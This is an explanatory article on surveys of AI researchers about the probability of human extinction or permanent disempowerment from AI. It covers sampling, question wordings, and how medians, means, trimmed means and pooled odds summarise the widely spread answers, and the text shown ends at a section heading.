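# What surveys of AI researchers say about extinction risk: medians, means and the minority with high estimates

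## What have AI researchers been asked about extinction, and who answered?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a questionnaire that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, sends to people who publish at leading AI venues. Katja Grace, the group's lead researcher, has run it four times, collecting answers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Many of the questions are about the pace of progress, such as when a machine will fold laundry as well as a shop assistant or write a best-selling novel. A few are about the long run, including the chance that AI will cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss of human power, and the answers to these are the survey's most quoted results.

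In October 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the same question about extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Readers who see only one of these figures can easily misread the results, concluding from the median that researchers see a small risk or from the mean that they put the odds of extinction at about one in six.

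The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, and the median is the middle answer when they are put in order. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%, the mean is 16% and the median is 5%. If the most worried person changes 62% to 12%, the mean drops to 6% but the median stays at 5%. Quartiles divide the ordered answers into four equal parts. Here the lower quartile is 2% and the upper quartile is 10%, and the middle half of the answers lies between them. For the 1,321 researchers, the quartiles were 19 percentage points apart. Since nobody can answer below zero, the upper quartile must have been at least 19%, so a quarter of the group gave that much or more.

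The extinction answers are strongly skewed to the right, meaning that they stretch much further above the middle than below it. People sometimes call them "heavy-tailed", but that term is for quantities with no upper limit, such as wealth, and a probability cannot exceed 100%. Because of that limit, one person among 1,321 switching from 0% to 100% would move the mean by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a few extreme answers could not have raised it to 16.2%. The lower half of the answers were all 5% or less and contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean, so the upper half must have averaged at least about 27%.

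Early news reports missed this distinction. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines of January 2024 were variations on the line that researchers think there is a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, as if the researchers had agreed on a number. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* wrongly calls the 5% the "mean prediction".

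### Whom AI Impacts invited

AI Impacts chooses a set of publication venues, collects the names of people who published there in the previous year, looks for their email addresses and emails them individually. Survey researchers call such a list a sampling frame. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the method, prefers this to having organisers judge for themselves who counts as an expert or letting people pass the questionnaire on to others.

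The 2016 and 2022 surveys drew on researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2016 results attracted wide attention in 2017 and appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2018. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to a random half of those who had published at the conferences in 2021, because another survey was using the other half of the addresses. The 2022 survey ran from 12 June to 3 August, and AI Impacts released the results in August.

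The 2023 round was far larger. AI Impacts added two general AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI), a third machine-learning conference (ICLR) and a journal (JMLR), and this time invited every author it could reach. It collected about 21,800 names and found addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses failed. Before the main mailing it ran a trial, described in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), in which 1,003 randomly chosen people were offered payment and another 1,003 were not. The group offered payment replied at a markedly higher rate, so the organisers offered everyone $50 or an equivalent gift to charity. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The survey ran from 5 to 24 October 2023, counting the advance notices. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, appeared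 as a preprint in January 2024 and in peer-reviewed form in October 2025.

The change in sampling frame seems to have done little to distort comparisons between years. Of the 2023 participants, 58% had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and Grace and colleagues found that this group's opinions closely matched those of the whole sample.

The newest figures come from the fourth round, for which AI Impacts collected answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the same six venues in 2023 and received 2,052 replies. It then removed nearly a quarter of the replies, which came from people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 for analysis.

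The table covers the three rounds with published answers to a question that asks directly about extinction.

| Survey | Invitations | Replies | Answers to the direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 (17%) | 311 |
| 2023 | 18,459 to working addresses | 2,778 (15%) | 2,637 |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 analysed | 1,489 |

The 2022 invitation count is an estimate from the number of replies and the response rate. The 311 answers in the last column for that year were split between two versions of the question, so they are weak evidence of any change between 2022 and 2023. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the questionnaire, compared with 73% in 2022. People who ignored the invitation may hold different views from those who replied, and this matters more as response rates fall.

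### What the respondents read

Two kinds of survey question touch on extinction. The older kind has results from 2016 onwards and depends on a concept that AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and consider whether such machines are feasible, not whether anyone adopts them.

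In the five-outcome question, respondents assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and consider how positive or negative they expect its overall impact on humanity to be "in the long run". They assign a probability to each of five outcomes, and the percentages must add up to 100. The outcomes are "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

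This question asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, even if they doubt it ever will. The label for the worst outcome gives extinction only as an example, so each respondent must decide what else is bad enough to belong there. Everyone receives the question, and in 2023 respondents had to answer it to continue.

The direct question comes near the end of the questionnaire and asks for a single probability. AI Impacts has used three wordings:

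- The general wording opens "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction" and continues "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species?"
- The loss-of-control wording puts "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in place of "future AI advances". Every other word is the same.
- The hundred-year wording, new in 2023, is the general wording with "within the next 100 years" at the end.

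None of the three wordings depends on HLMI, and only the hundred-year wording has a time limit. All three cover disempowerment as well as extinction, so a researcher who expects humanity to survive under the permanent rule of machines, or of a few people who own them, could give a high answer without expecting anyone to die. Headlines about AI wiping out humanity leave out disempowerment.

Each respondent sees only one wording. In 2023 the software randomly gave the general wording to about half of the participants and each of the others to about a quarter. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be similar in age, country, temperament and everything else, so a difference between their answers that is too large for chance must come from the wording. The method cannot show how a particular person would have answered under another wording.

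Only 655 people answered the hundred-year wording in 2023, and some critics mistakenly concluded that most participants had skipped the question of extinction. Grace points out that 95% of all respondents answered one of the three wordings and 97% answered the five-outcome question.

A question about catastrophe within a century, or about catastrophe from loss of control over AI, covers only some of the catastrophes that AI might cause, so neither should draw higher answers than the general question. In 2023, the mean answer to the hundred-year question was indeed lower, at 14.4% against 16.2%, but the median answer to the loss-of-control question was 10%, twice that of the general question. Different people answered those last two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result is a first sign that the wording may affect the answers.

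Grace and colleagues consider the answers to the two kinds of question mostly consistent, since the medians were all 5% or 10%. They suggest that respondents who assigned probability to "extremely bad" outcomes were thinking mainly of extinction and comparable disasters. The means fit this interpretation less well. In 2023 the mean was 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes and between 14.4% and 19.4% for the three direct wordings.

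### The field and the risk community

In these surveys, "the field" means people who recently published at the chosen venues. That includes a doctoral student with one co-authored paper at ICML, but not an engineer who trains large models at a company and publishes nothing, or an economist who has studied automation for decades. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts itself warns that the 2024 sample probably contains too few researchers from the companies that build the most advanced systems, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues.

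The risk community consists of people who work on, fund or organise around reducing catastrophic risk from AI. Some are technical researchers, and others make grants, write policy or run campaigns. Unlike the research field, the community is defined by its members' purpose rather than their publication record, and nobody keeps a list of members to sample from.

Grace acknowledges that the organisers' affiliations connect them with the AI safety community. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk, paid for the research in the journal paper, and critics have asked whether the survey leans towards the results its funders want. Grace answers that money for such work is easy to find, and that much of the budget goes to respondents to keep the sample from being biased. She says it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing a bias and then reintroduce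 it. This is an argument about motive. A firmer safeguard is that AI Impacts has put the full questionnaire and the anonymised 2023 answers online, so anyone can check the wording or recompute a median.

People compare the two groups because each side in the argument over AI risk wants to cite the field in its support. People who regard fear of extinction as the preoccupation of a small circle take the gap between that circle's estimates and the field's as evidence that its members have talked themselves into the fear. People who share the fear cite the same survey as evidence that many ordinary researchers do too. Grace makes a modest version of this second argument when she writes that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried, and that the answers show this is false.

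Either argument requires a single number to represent the field, and the choice between the median and the mean matters a lot. For example, a safety researcher's estimate of 30% would be six times the field's 2023 median under the general wording of the question, but less than twice its mean. The researcher would therefore look like an outlier if compared with the median, and like a somewhat gloomy colleague if compared with the mean.

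The groups also overlap. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent machine-learning researchers to warn of extreme risks, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, both took part in the 2023 survey and agreed to let Grace and colleagues print their names. Grace estimates a rough upper limit on the share of respondents from the safety community by assuming that all of them would report having thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The questionnaire explains this answer as a particular interest in the subject, and 10.3% of respondents chose it in 2023.

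## How are the answers spread?

The table gives results by year for the five-outcome question and for the direct question, which AI Impacts introduced in 2022. For the five-outcome question, it covers only the probability respondents gave to "extremely bad" outcomes. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of an answer from the mean, and the interquartile range is the distance between the lower and upper quartiles. Both are in percentage points.

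| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Interquartile range | Gave 10% or more | Gave 25% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-outcome, "extremely bad" | 2016 | 355 | 5% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Five-outcome, "extremely bad" | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | – | – | 48% | – |
| Five-outcome, "extremely bad" | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | – | – | 38% | 10% |
| Direct, general | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 | 19 | – | – |
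| Direct, general | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 | 19 | 47% | – |
| Direct, general | 2024 | – | 10% | 18.3% | – | – | – | – |
| Direct, loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 | 29 | – | – |
| Direct, loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 | 29 | 51% | – |
| Direct, hundred years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 | 19.9 | 41% | – |
| Direct, three wordings pooled | 2024 | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% | – | – | 51% | 26% |

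Dashes stand for missing figures. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 figures come from Portfolio, except for the median in the last row, which comes from the Czech news site SMARTmania's article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

The answers have a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 points, which is a wide spread. They can't follow a bell curve, because a bell curve with those figures would put about a quarter of the answers below zero. With that mean, the standard deviation would be largest, at about 37 points, if 16.2% of the researchers answered 100% and the rest answered 0%. The actual figure is closer to that maximum than to zero, which is what it would be if everyone gave the same answer.

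### The 2023 answers from lowest to highest

The 1,321 answers to the general wording in 2023 are the best documented. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, examined the raw data and found that answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. At least one researcher in twenty therefore answered 0%, and about one in twenty, or some 66 people, answered 70% or more.

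The quartiles for the general wording were 19 points apart. People asked for a probability tend to choose round numbers, so the quartiles were probably 1% and 20%. By the same reasoning, they were probably 1% and 30% for the loss-of-control wording, where the gap was 29 points, and 0.1% and 20% for the hundred-year wording, where it was 19.9 points. If this is right, a quarter of those who read the general wording put the risk at 1% or less. That quarter includes everyone who answered zero, so between a twentieth and a quarter of those readers answered exactly zero.

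The published figures also contain firmer evidence that answers cluster at round numbers. At least half of the researchers answered 5% or less to the general wording, and another 47% answered 10% or more, so at most about 3% of them gave an answer in between. A smooth spread of opinion would not leave such a gap, so researchers who thought the risk was in that range probably wrote down 5% or 10%.

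Above the hole, up to 22% of the researchers gave answers from 10% to just under 20%, and about a quarter gave 20% or more. If the quartiles were 1% and 20%, the same arithmetic that gives an average of at least 27% for the upper half gives at least 38% for the top quarter. Some researchers in the top quarter answered 20% or 25% and others 90%, so the group includes both people who think humanity will probably survive and people who think it probably won't.

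How lopsided the answers look depends on the axis. On an ordinary axis from 0% to 100%, half of the answers fall in the bottom twentieth and the rest are spread over the remaining space. Kauk uses a logarithmic axis, on which every tenfold increase takes up the same length, so 0.1% is as far from 1% as 10% is from 100%. Because a logarithmic axis cannot show zero, he puts every answer of 0.1% or less at the bottom edge. This axis spreads out the low answers and compresses the high ones. If the quartiles are 1% and 20%, the median of 5% lies almost midway between them, because it is five times the lower quartile and the upper quartile is four times the median.

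Both pictures are valid. The ordinary axis suits readers who want to know how much probability researchers put on catastrophe, because the difference between 0.1% and 1% is small for that purpose. The logarithmic axis is better for comparing ratios, since it gives that tenfold difference the same weight as the difference between 5% and 50%. Estimates among the less worried half can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, which can't be seen on the ordinary axis.

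To compare the researchers with AI systems, Kauk put the general wording to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% of the models between 3.5% and 15.8% and a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The researchers' answers varied five times as much. Kauk suspects that the models partly repeat published polls, so their agreement is poor evidence about the risk itself. It does suggest what a consensus on this question would look like, and the researchers are far from one.

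### Hopes and fears in the same answer

The direct question yields one number from each person, while the five-outcome question yields five. Grace (2017), *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, a blog post on the first survey, charts 355 of these five-part answers side by side. Each researcher has one column, split between the five outcomes, and the columns are arranged roughly in order of optimism.

AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) has the equivalent chart for 2022, with the columns ordered instead by the probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes. The width of a group of columns shows the share of people in it, and the total area for an outcome shows its mean probability. The means for 2022 were 24% for "extremely good", 26% for "on balance good", 18% for "more or less neutral", 17% for "on balance bad" and 14% for "extremely bad". On average, researchers put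 50% on the two good outcomes and 31% on the two bad ones.

Medians for the separate outcomes are harder to interpret together. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 2016 medians, from best outcome to worst, were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. These add up to 80%, not 100%, because the researcher with the median answer for one outcome usually doesn't have the median answer for another, so there may be no researcher who gave all five answers.

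In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes. Net optimists, their term for people who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, made up 68.3% of respondents, but 48.4% of them still gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among net pessimists, 58.6% gave "extremely good" outcomes at least a 5% chance.

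Of all respondents, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes. Net optimists who did so made up 33% of the whole sample (48.4% of 68.3%). So more than half of the people who saw a serious chance of something like extinction also expected, on balance, that advanced AI would turn out well.

Some net optimists still put at least 10% of the probability on "extremely bad" outcomes. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave these outcomes at least that much, but only 31.7% of the sample were not net optimists, so at least about one in six of the 38% must have been net optimists. The true share is probably a good deal higher. Grace and colleagues observe that many people with high probabilities of bad outcomes also had high probabilities of good ones. The overlap must shrink as the threshold rises, and nobody who puts more than half of the probability on "extremely bad" outcomes can be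 a net optimist.

Suppose one researcher gives 50% to "extremely good" outcomes, 20% to "on balance good", 10% to neutral, 5% to "on balance bad" and 15% to "extremely bad". Another gives 0% to "extremely good", 10% to "on balance good", 25% to neutral, 50% to "on balance bad" and 15% to "extremely bad". If both also answered 15% when asked directly about extinction, their answers to that question would be identical. They would probably still disagree about whether to slow AI down, because the first sees a good chance of enormous benefits and the second expects AI to do more harm than good.

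AI Impacts sums up the 2023 answers by remarking that there were few confident optimists or pessimists, which is a reason not to treat an estimate of extinction risk as a measure of pessimism. A high estimate also doesn't show what someone wants done. Grace points out that a person who gives a high probability to an "extremely bad" outcome might not support safety research, because they may think the situation is hopeless.

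Grace and colleagues take the wide scatter as a sign that no strong evidence, understood by all experts, makes catastrophe either certain or implausible. That seems a fair reading, since people who publish at the same conferences would presumably agree more if they all knew of such evidence. But the scatter is equally consistent with most respondents having given the question little thought, in which case we would learn less from it about the evidence than about how much attention they had paid to it.

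### What has changed since 2016

The median probability that researchers gave to "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But the share who gave these outcomes 50% or more rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022, according to AI Impacts, or from about 11 of 355 people to about 50 of 559. Over the same years, the median for "extremely good" outcomes fell from 20% to 10%.

On the five-outcome question, the mean probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The share of respondents who gave them a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. In 2022, 9% of respondents gave them at least 50%, while in 2023 only 10% gave them at least 25%.

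Answers to the direct question give no sign that researchers became less worried in the year after ChatGPT appeared. For the general wording, the mean was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, and the median and interquartile range were the same in both years. Answers to the loss-of-control wording barely changed either. Part of the fall in the five-outcome answers may come from who gave them. In 2022, 559 of the 738 participants answered that question. In 2023, when participants could not continue without answering, 2,704 of 2,778 did. If the people who did not answer in 2022 were less worried than those who did, the 2022 figures were too high. The 2022 samples for the direct question were small, so they could also have hidden a modest fall there.

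The median for the general wording doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the answers shifted less than this suggests. Hardly anyone in 2023 answered between 5% and 10%, and 47% of the researchers already answered 10% or more. An increase of about three percentage points in that share was enough to double the median. The mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%.

Pooling the three wordings gives a steadier comparison. Portfolio reports a pooled mean of 18.2% for 2024, with 51% of respondents giving 10% or more. Weighting the 2023 results by the number of people who answered each wording gives a mean of about 16.6%, with about 47% giving 10% or more. If AI Impacts divided the wordings among respondents in similar proportions in both years, the share giving 10% or more rose by four or five points. That increase is modest, but it is more than chance would usually produce between samples of 2,637 and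 1,489 people. It may be due in part to who replied.

### Where the minority begins

News reports and advocates often use 10% as the line between worried researchers and the rest. Because 10% is a popular answer, the size of the worried group depends heavily on whether it includes people who gave exactly that answer. The main text of the 2023 paper gives the shares of 41% to 51% as researchers who estimated a "greater than 10%" chance, while the caption to a chart of the same shares in the preprint has "10% or higher". The caption must be right, because the share for the loss-of-control wording was 51.4% and the median was exactly 10%. If 51.4% had answered more than 10%, the median would have been above 10%.

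In 2024, slightly more than half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. The claim that "a sizable minority of AI researchers" sees a one-in-ten risk was a fair description of the 2023 answers to the five-outcome question, but it understates how common the view is in the newest direct answers.

A smaller group gave estimates of at least 25%. In 2024 this was 26% of respondents, or about 390 people. For 2023, the quartiles set limits on the share. The upper quartile for the loss-of-control wording must have been at least 29%, so at least a quarter of those who read it gave more than 25%. For the other two wordings, the upper quartile must have been below 25%, so at most a quarter did. The 25% threshold is a convention, and it leaves out everyone who answered 20%, which was probably a common reply.

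The size of this high-estimate minority also depends on the question. In 2023, only one respondent in ten gave a probability of 25% or more to "extremely bad" outcomes on the five-outcome question. The same people also answered one of the direct wordings, which AI Impacts assigned at random, so about a tenth of the group asked about loss of control should have given 25% or more to "extremely bad" outcomes. But at least a quarter of that group gave 25% or more to extinction or disempowerment through loss of control. Roughly one in seven of them, or more, must therefore have given 25% or more on the direct question and less than 25% to all "extremely bad" outcomes combined. Either these people did not count disempowerment as extremely bad, or their estimates changed with the question.

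## Why do the mean, the median and pooled odds differ, and what is each good for?

To illustrate the differences, suppose ten researchers answer the direct question with 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 80%. As in the real 2023 answers, most of these are low and a few are much higher.

The ten answers add up to 174.1, so the mean is 17.4%. With an even number of answers, the median is halfway between the middle two, which here are both 5%. A trimmed mean is the mean of the answers left after removing the same number from each end. Without the 0.1% and the 80%, the remaining eight answers add up to 94 and average 11.75%. Removing two from each end gives 7.2%, and removing four leaves only the middle two, so the result is the median.

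"Pooled odds" are the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The ten answers become odds of about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.0526, 0.0526, 0.111, 0.25, 1 and 4. Multiplying them together and taking the tenth root gives 0.0604. Dividing that by one plus itself turns it back into a probability, and 0.0604 ÷ 1.0604 is 5.7%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the average back to a probability gives the same result.

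In the table, p₁ to pₙ are the n answers and o₁ to oₙ are the corresponding odds. The last two columns show what happens when one researcher at either end gives a more extreme answer.

| Summary | Formula | Ten answers | If 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | If 80% becomes 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ) ÷ n | 17.4% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Median | middle answer, or halfway between the two middle answers | 5% | 5% | 5% |
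| Trimmed mean | mean after removing the k lowest and k highest answers (here k = 1) | 11.8% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | G ÷ (1 + G), where G = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n) and oᵢ = pᵢ ÷ (1 − pᵢ) | 5.7% | 2.9% | 9.5% |

The mean depends on differences between answers, and pooled odds depend on ratios. The two most worried researchers account for 130 of the 174.1 points, or three quarters of the mean, while the five lowest answers together account for about a twentieth. Lowering the calmest researcher's answer from 0.1% to 0.0001% would barely change the mean. But it would make one of the ten odds a thousand times smaller, which would roughly halve the pooled odds, because the tenth root of a thousand is about 2.

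Pooling odds doesn't work if any answer is exactly 0%. The odds for that answer are zero, so the product is zero even if the other nine researchers give high estimates. An answer of 100% has infinite odds, and a set that contains both 0% and 100% has no pooled value. Kauk found that the actual 2023 answers ranged from 0% to 100%, so they included both.

Anyone calculating pooled odds for the survey must therefore replace the zeros with some small number, and the result depends on the number chosen. At least a twentieth of those who read the general wording answered 0%, and probably no more than a quarter did. Replacing the zeros with 0.0001% instead of 0.1% lowers the pooled odds by 29% if a twentieth answered 0%, and by 82% if a quarter did.

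The choice between the mean, the median and pooled odds matters only because the researchers disagree so much. The language models in Kauk's study largely agreed with one another, and their mean of 10.2% was almost the same as their median. The researchers' mean was more than three times their median.

### How much of the real mean comes from the high estimates?

Nobody needs the raw answers to work out roughly how much the high-estimate minority contributes to the mean. The shares that Portfolio gives for the 2024 round, the subject of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, are enough to set limits. With the three wordings pooled, the mean was 18.2%, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, and 26% gave 25% or more. This divides the respondents into three groups:

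- 49% gave less than 10%. They supplied between 0 and 4.9 points of the mean (49% of 10).
- 25% gave at least 10% but less than 25%. They supplied between 2.5 points (25% of 10) and 6.25 points (25% of 25).
- 26% gave 25% or more. They supplied the rest.

The minority accounts for between 39% and 86% of the mean, depending on how everyone else answered within their groups' ranges. If the other two groups all gave the highest answers in their ranges, they contribute 4.9 + 6.25 = 11.15 percentage points, which leaves 7.05 for the minority. If they all gave the lowest, they contribute 2.5 points, which leaves 15.7. The minority's average answer was therefore between 27% and 60%.

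Quartiles narrow the range for the minority's share of the mean. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that the quartiles of the December 2024 answers were 1%, 10% and 25%. He doesn't say which wording they belong to, but they fit Portfolio's pooled shares. If they apply to the pooled answers, the lowest quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and contributed at most 0.25 points to the mean. The next 24% contributed at most 2.4 points. The limit for everyone outside the minority then falls to 8.9 points, so the minority contributed at least 9.3 points, or 51% of the mean. The same reasoning lowers the upper limit on the minority's share slightly, to 85%.

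The minority's share of the mean is probably well above the lower limit, because reaching that limit would require everyone in the lower groups to answer at the top of their range. Suppose the lowest quarter averaged 0.5%, the next group 4%, and the group between 10% and 25% averaged 14%, which allows for many answers of exactly 10%. These three groups would then contribute about 4.6 percentage points to the mean, and the minority the remaining three quarters or so. These averages are guesses, but they would have to be quite different to bring the minority's share down to half.

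The 74% of respondents who gave less than 25% had an average estimate between 4% and 12%, so most respondents do not put the risk near the mean of 18.2%. But the 26% who gave 25% or more are too large a group to be just a few people with unusual views.

In 2023, the 5% of respondents with the highest estimates accounted for less than a third of the 16.2% mean. By Kauk's percentiles, they all answered 70% or more, which contributed between 3.5 and 5 percentage points. Most of the rest of the mean came from people who answered 10%, 20%, 30% or 50%.

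A small group of high estimates contributed less of the mean in the answers to the five-outcome question. In 2023 the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes was 9%, and Grace and colleagues found that one respondent in ten gave them 25% or more. That tenth contributed at least 2.5 points, or 28% of the mean. It contributed at most 58%, because 38% of respondents gave 10% or more and 57.8% gave 5% or more, so those below 25% must have contributed at least 3.8 points. The mean was also closer to the median, which was 5%.

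### Why the median doubled in a year

The median for the general wording doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose by about an eighth. The medians alone would therefore suggest a much larger increase in researchers' worry than the means do.

Few respondents answer between 5% and 10%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from one to the other. If respondents are lined up from least to most worried, the median is the answer of the person in the middle. Between the two surveys, the start of the 10% group moved forward a few places and reached the middle, so the median became 10%.

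If three people in a hundred change their answer from 5% to 10%, the mean rises by 0.15 points. The mean rose by 2.1 points, so most of the increase must have come from changes elsewhere in the distribution, which do not affect the median. If the answers had been spread smoothly, with about 2% of respondents at each percentage point near the middle, the same three people in a hundred moving up would have raised the median by a point or two.

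Chance also plays some part. With 1,321 respondents, a share of 47% has a standard error (the typical error from random sampling) of about 1.4 points, so a slightly different set of respondents could have put the 2023 median very close to the jump. The standard error of the 2023 mean was about 0.6 points, so chance could also account for some of the 2.1-point increase, which is probably real but modest.

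Because the median moves in steps, it can also hide changes. On the five-outcome question, the share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 10% fell by ten percentage points between 2022 and 2023, but the median stayed at 5%. It would have stayed there as long as that share was below half and more than half of respondents still gave at least 5%.

The same effect makes the medians exaggerate how much the wording changes the answers. In 2023 the median for the loss-of-control wording was twice that for the general wording, but the mean was only a fifth higher. The median doubled because the share of respondents who gave 10% or more was just over half for the loss-of-control wording (51%) and just under half for the general one (47%).

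The share of respondents above a fixed threshold is more informative than the median for comparing years or questions. A rise from 47% to about 51% describes the change without exaggerating it. Reporting shares at two or three thresholds is even better, because a single threshold can hide changes above or below it.

### What the mean assumes

Suppose an official has no opinion about AI and wants to base one on the survey. She thinks that one of the n respondents has the correct view of how AI will develop and that each is equally likely to be that person. She would adopt that person's probability if she knew who it was. By the rules of probability, her own estimate must then be the mean, which she gets by multiplying each answer by 1/n, the chance that its author is right, and adding up the results. If she trusts some respondents more than others, she can use a weighted mean, replacing 1/n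 with unequal weights that add up to one.

The main argument for the mean is that it suits decisions about large losses. To find the expected loss, an official multiplies the loss by the probability, so an answer of 80% counts sixteen times as much as an answer of 5%. Someone who uses the median discards the size of the high answers, although those answers describe the outcomes with the largest losses.

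When a question has several outcomes, the means must also add up to 100%, apart from rounding. The medians need not, and for the five-outcome question in 2016 they did not.

Grace and colleagues use the same kind of averaging for their forecasts of dates. Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which they thought a machine would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching a milestone. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, using a gamma distribution, which suits waiting times because it has no negative values. The mean of these curves gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. The most quoted result on extinction, however, is a median, so a news story that gives 2047 as the date and 5% as the risk mixes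 two methods of combining the same people's opinions.

The weak point of the mean is the assumption that all respondents are equally likely to be right. Who is in the sample depends on university hiring, company policy and which research topics are popular. If a laboratory hired fifty more researchers who were pessimistic about AI, the mean would rise even though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

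The mean is especially sensitive to the weight given to the highest answers. In the ten-answer example, halving the weight of the two highest answers lowers the mean from 17.4% to 12.1%, while halving the weight of the two lowest raises it only to 19.3%. Anyone who relies on the mean therefore needs a view on whether the high answers deserve as much trust as the rest.

Errors can also push the mean in one direction. Grace and colleagues point out that averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate even when the individual predictions are poor. This works when errors are as likely to be too high as too low, which isn't the case near zero because nobody can answer below 0%. If 100 researchers all believe the risk is 1%, but five of them misread the question or click carelessly and answer 50%, the mean becomes 3.45%.

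The survey shows some evidence of this kind of error. On a question about how much slower AI progress would have been with half as much of an input such as funding or computing power, Grace and colleagues received many more answers of exactly 0% and exactly 100% than they expected, and suspected that some respondents had misunderstood it. If the same thing happened with extinction, the mistaken zeros would have lowered the mean slightly and the mistaken hundreds would have raised it a lot. One mistaken 100% in every fifty answers adds about two percentage points to the mean.

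The standard error of 0.6 points means that another random sample of similar respondents would probably give a mean within about 1.2 points of 16.2%. It describes only how precisely the survey estimates the average answer of such researchers. Their beliefs could be wrong by many times that amount, and that error would not shrink if AI Impacts surveyed ten times as many people. Grace and colleagues make the same distinction about their forecasts of dates, attributing a narrower confidence interval in 2023 to the larger sample rather than to growing agreement.

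### What the median leaves out

The median is the natural choice for describing researchers' views rather than estimating the risk. Grace and colleagues express it as a claim about people that is hard to misunderstand, writing that a majority of participants saw at least a 5% chance of extinction or a comparable disaster.

Careless answers also have little effect on the median. In the example of the 100 researchers who believe the risk is 1%, the median stays at 1% until about half of them answer wrongly. The median is also the number with the smallest average distance to the individual answers. The ten invented answers are on average 15.6 points from the median and 19.6 points from the mean.

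A few wild answers have little effect on the median, but neither do a few well-founded ones, or even many. Suppose that 51 researchers out of 100 are certain that AI poses no danger and 49 are certain that it will kill everyone. The median is 0%. That correctly describes a majority, but an official who planned for a 0% risk would be reckless. The real answers are less extreme, but they have a milder form of the same problem. If everybody in the upper half gave much higher estimates and the middle answers stayed the same, the median would not change.

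A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median, and we can estimate it roughly for the 2023 answers to the general wording. The lowest 5% of those answers were all zeros, so they add nothing to the mean, and the highest 5% contribute between 3.5 and 5 percentage points. Removing both groups and dividing what is left by the remaining 90% gives a trimmed mean of between 12.4% and 14.1%, which is still more than twice the median.

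Statisticians like trimmed means because they make comparisons steadier. Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test, which compares trimmed means, to check whether the expected date for the automation of all occupations had changed between 2022 and 2023. Trimming is harder to defend for extinction risk. It removes the same number of answers from each end, but because the answers are bunched near zero, removing the high ones has nearly all the effect. If the mean is 16%, removing an answer of 90% changes it much more than removing an answer of 0%. Trimming may be right if the high answers are mistakes, but if they are sincere, it discards the opinions of the people who see the most danger.

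### The case for pooled odds

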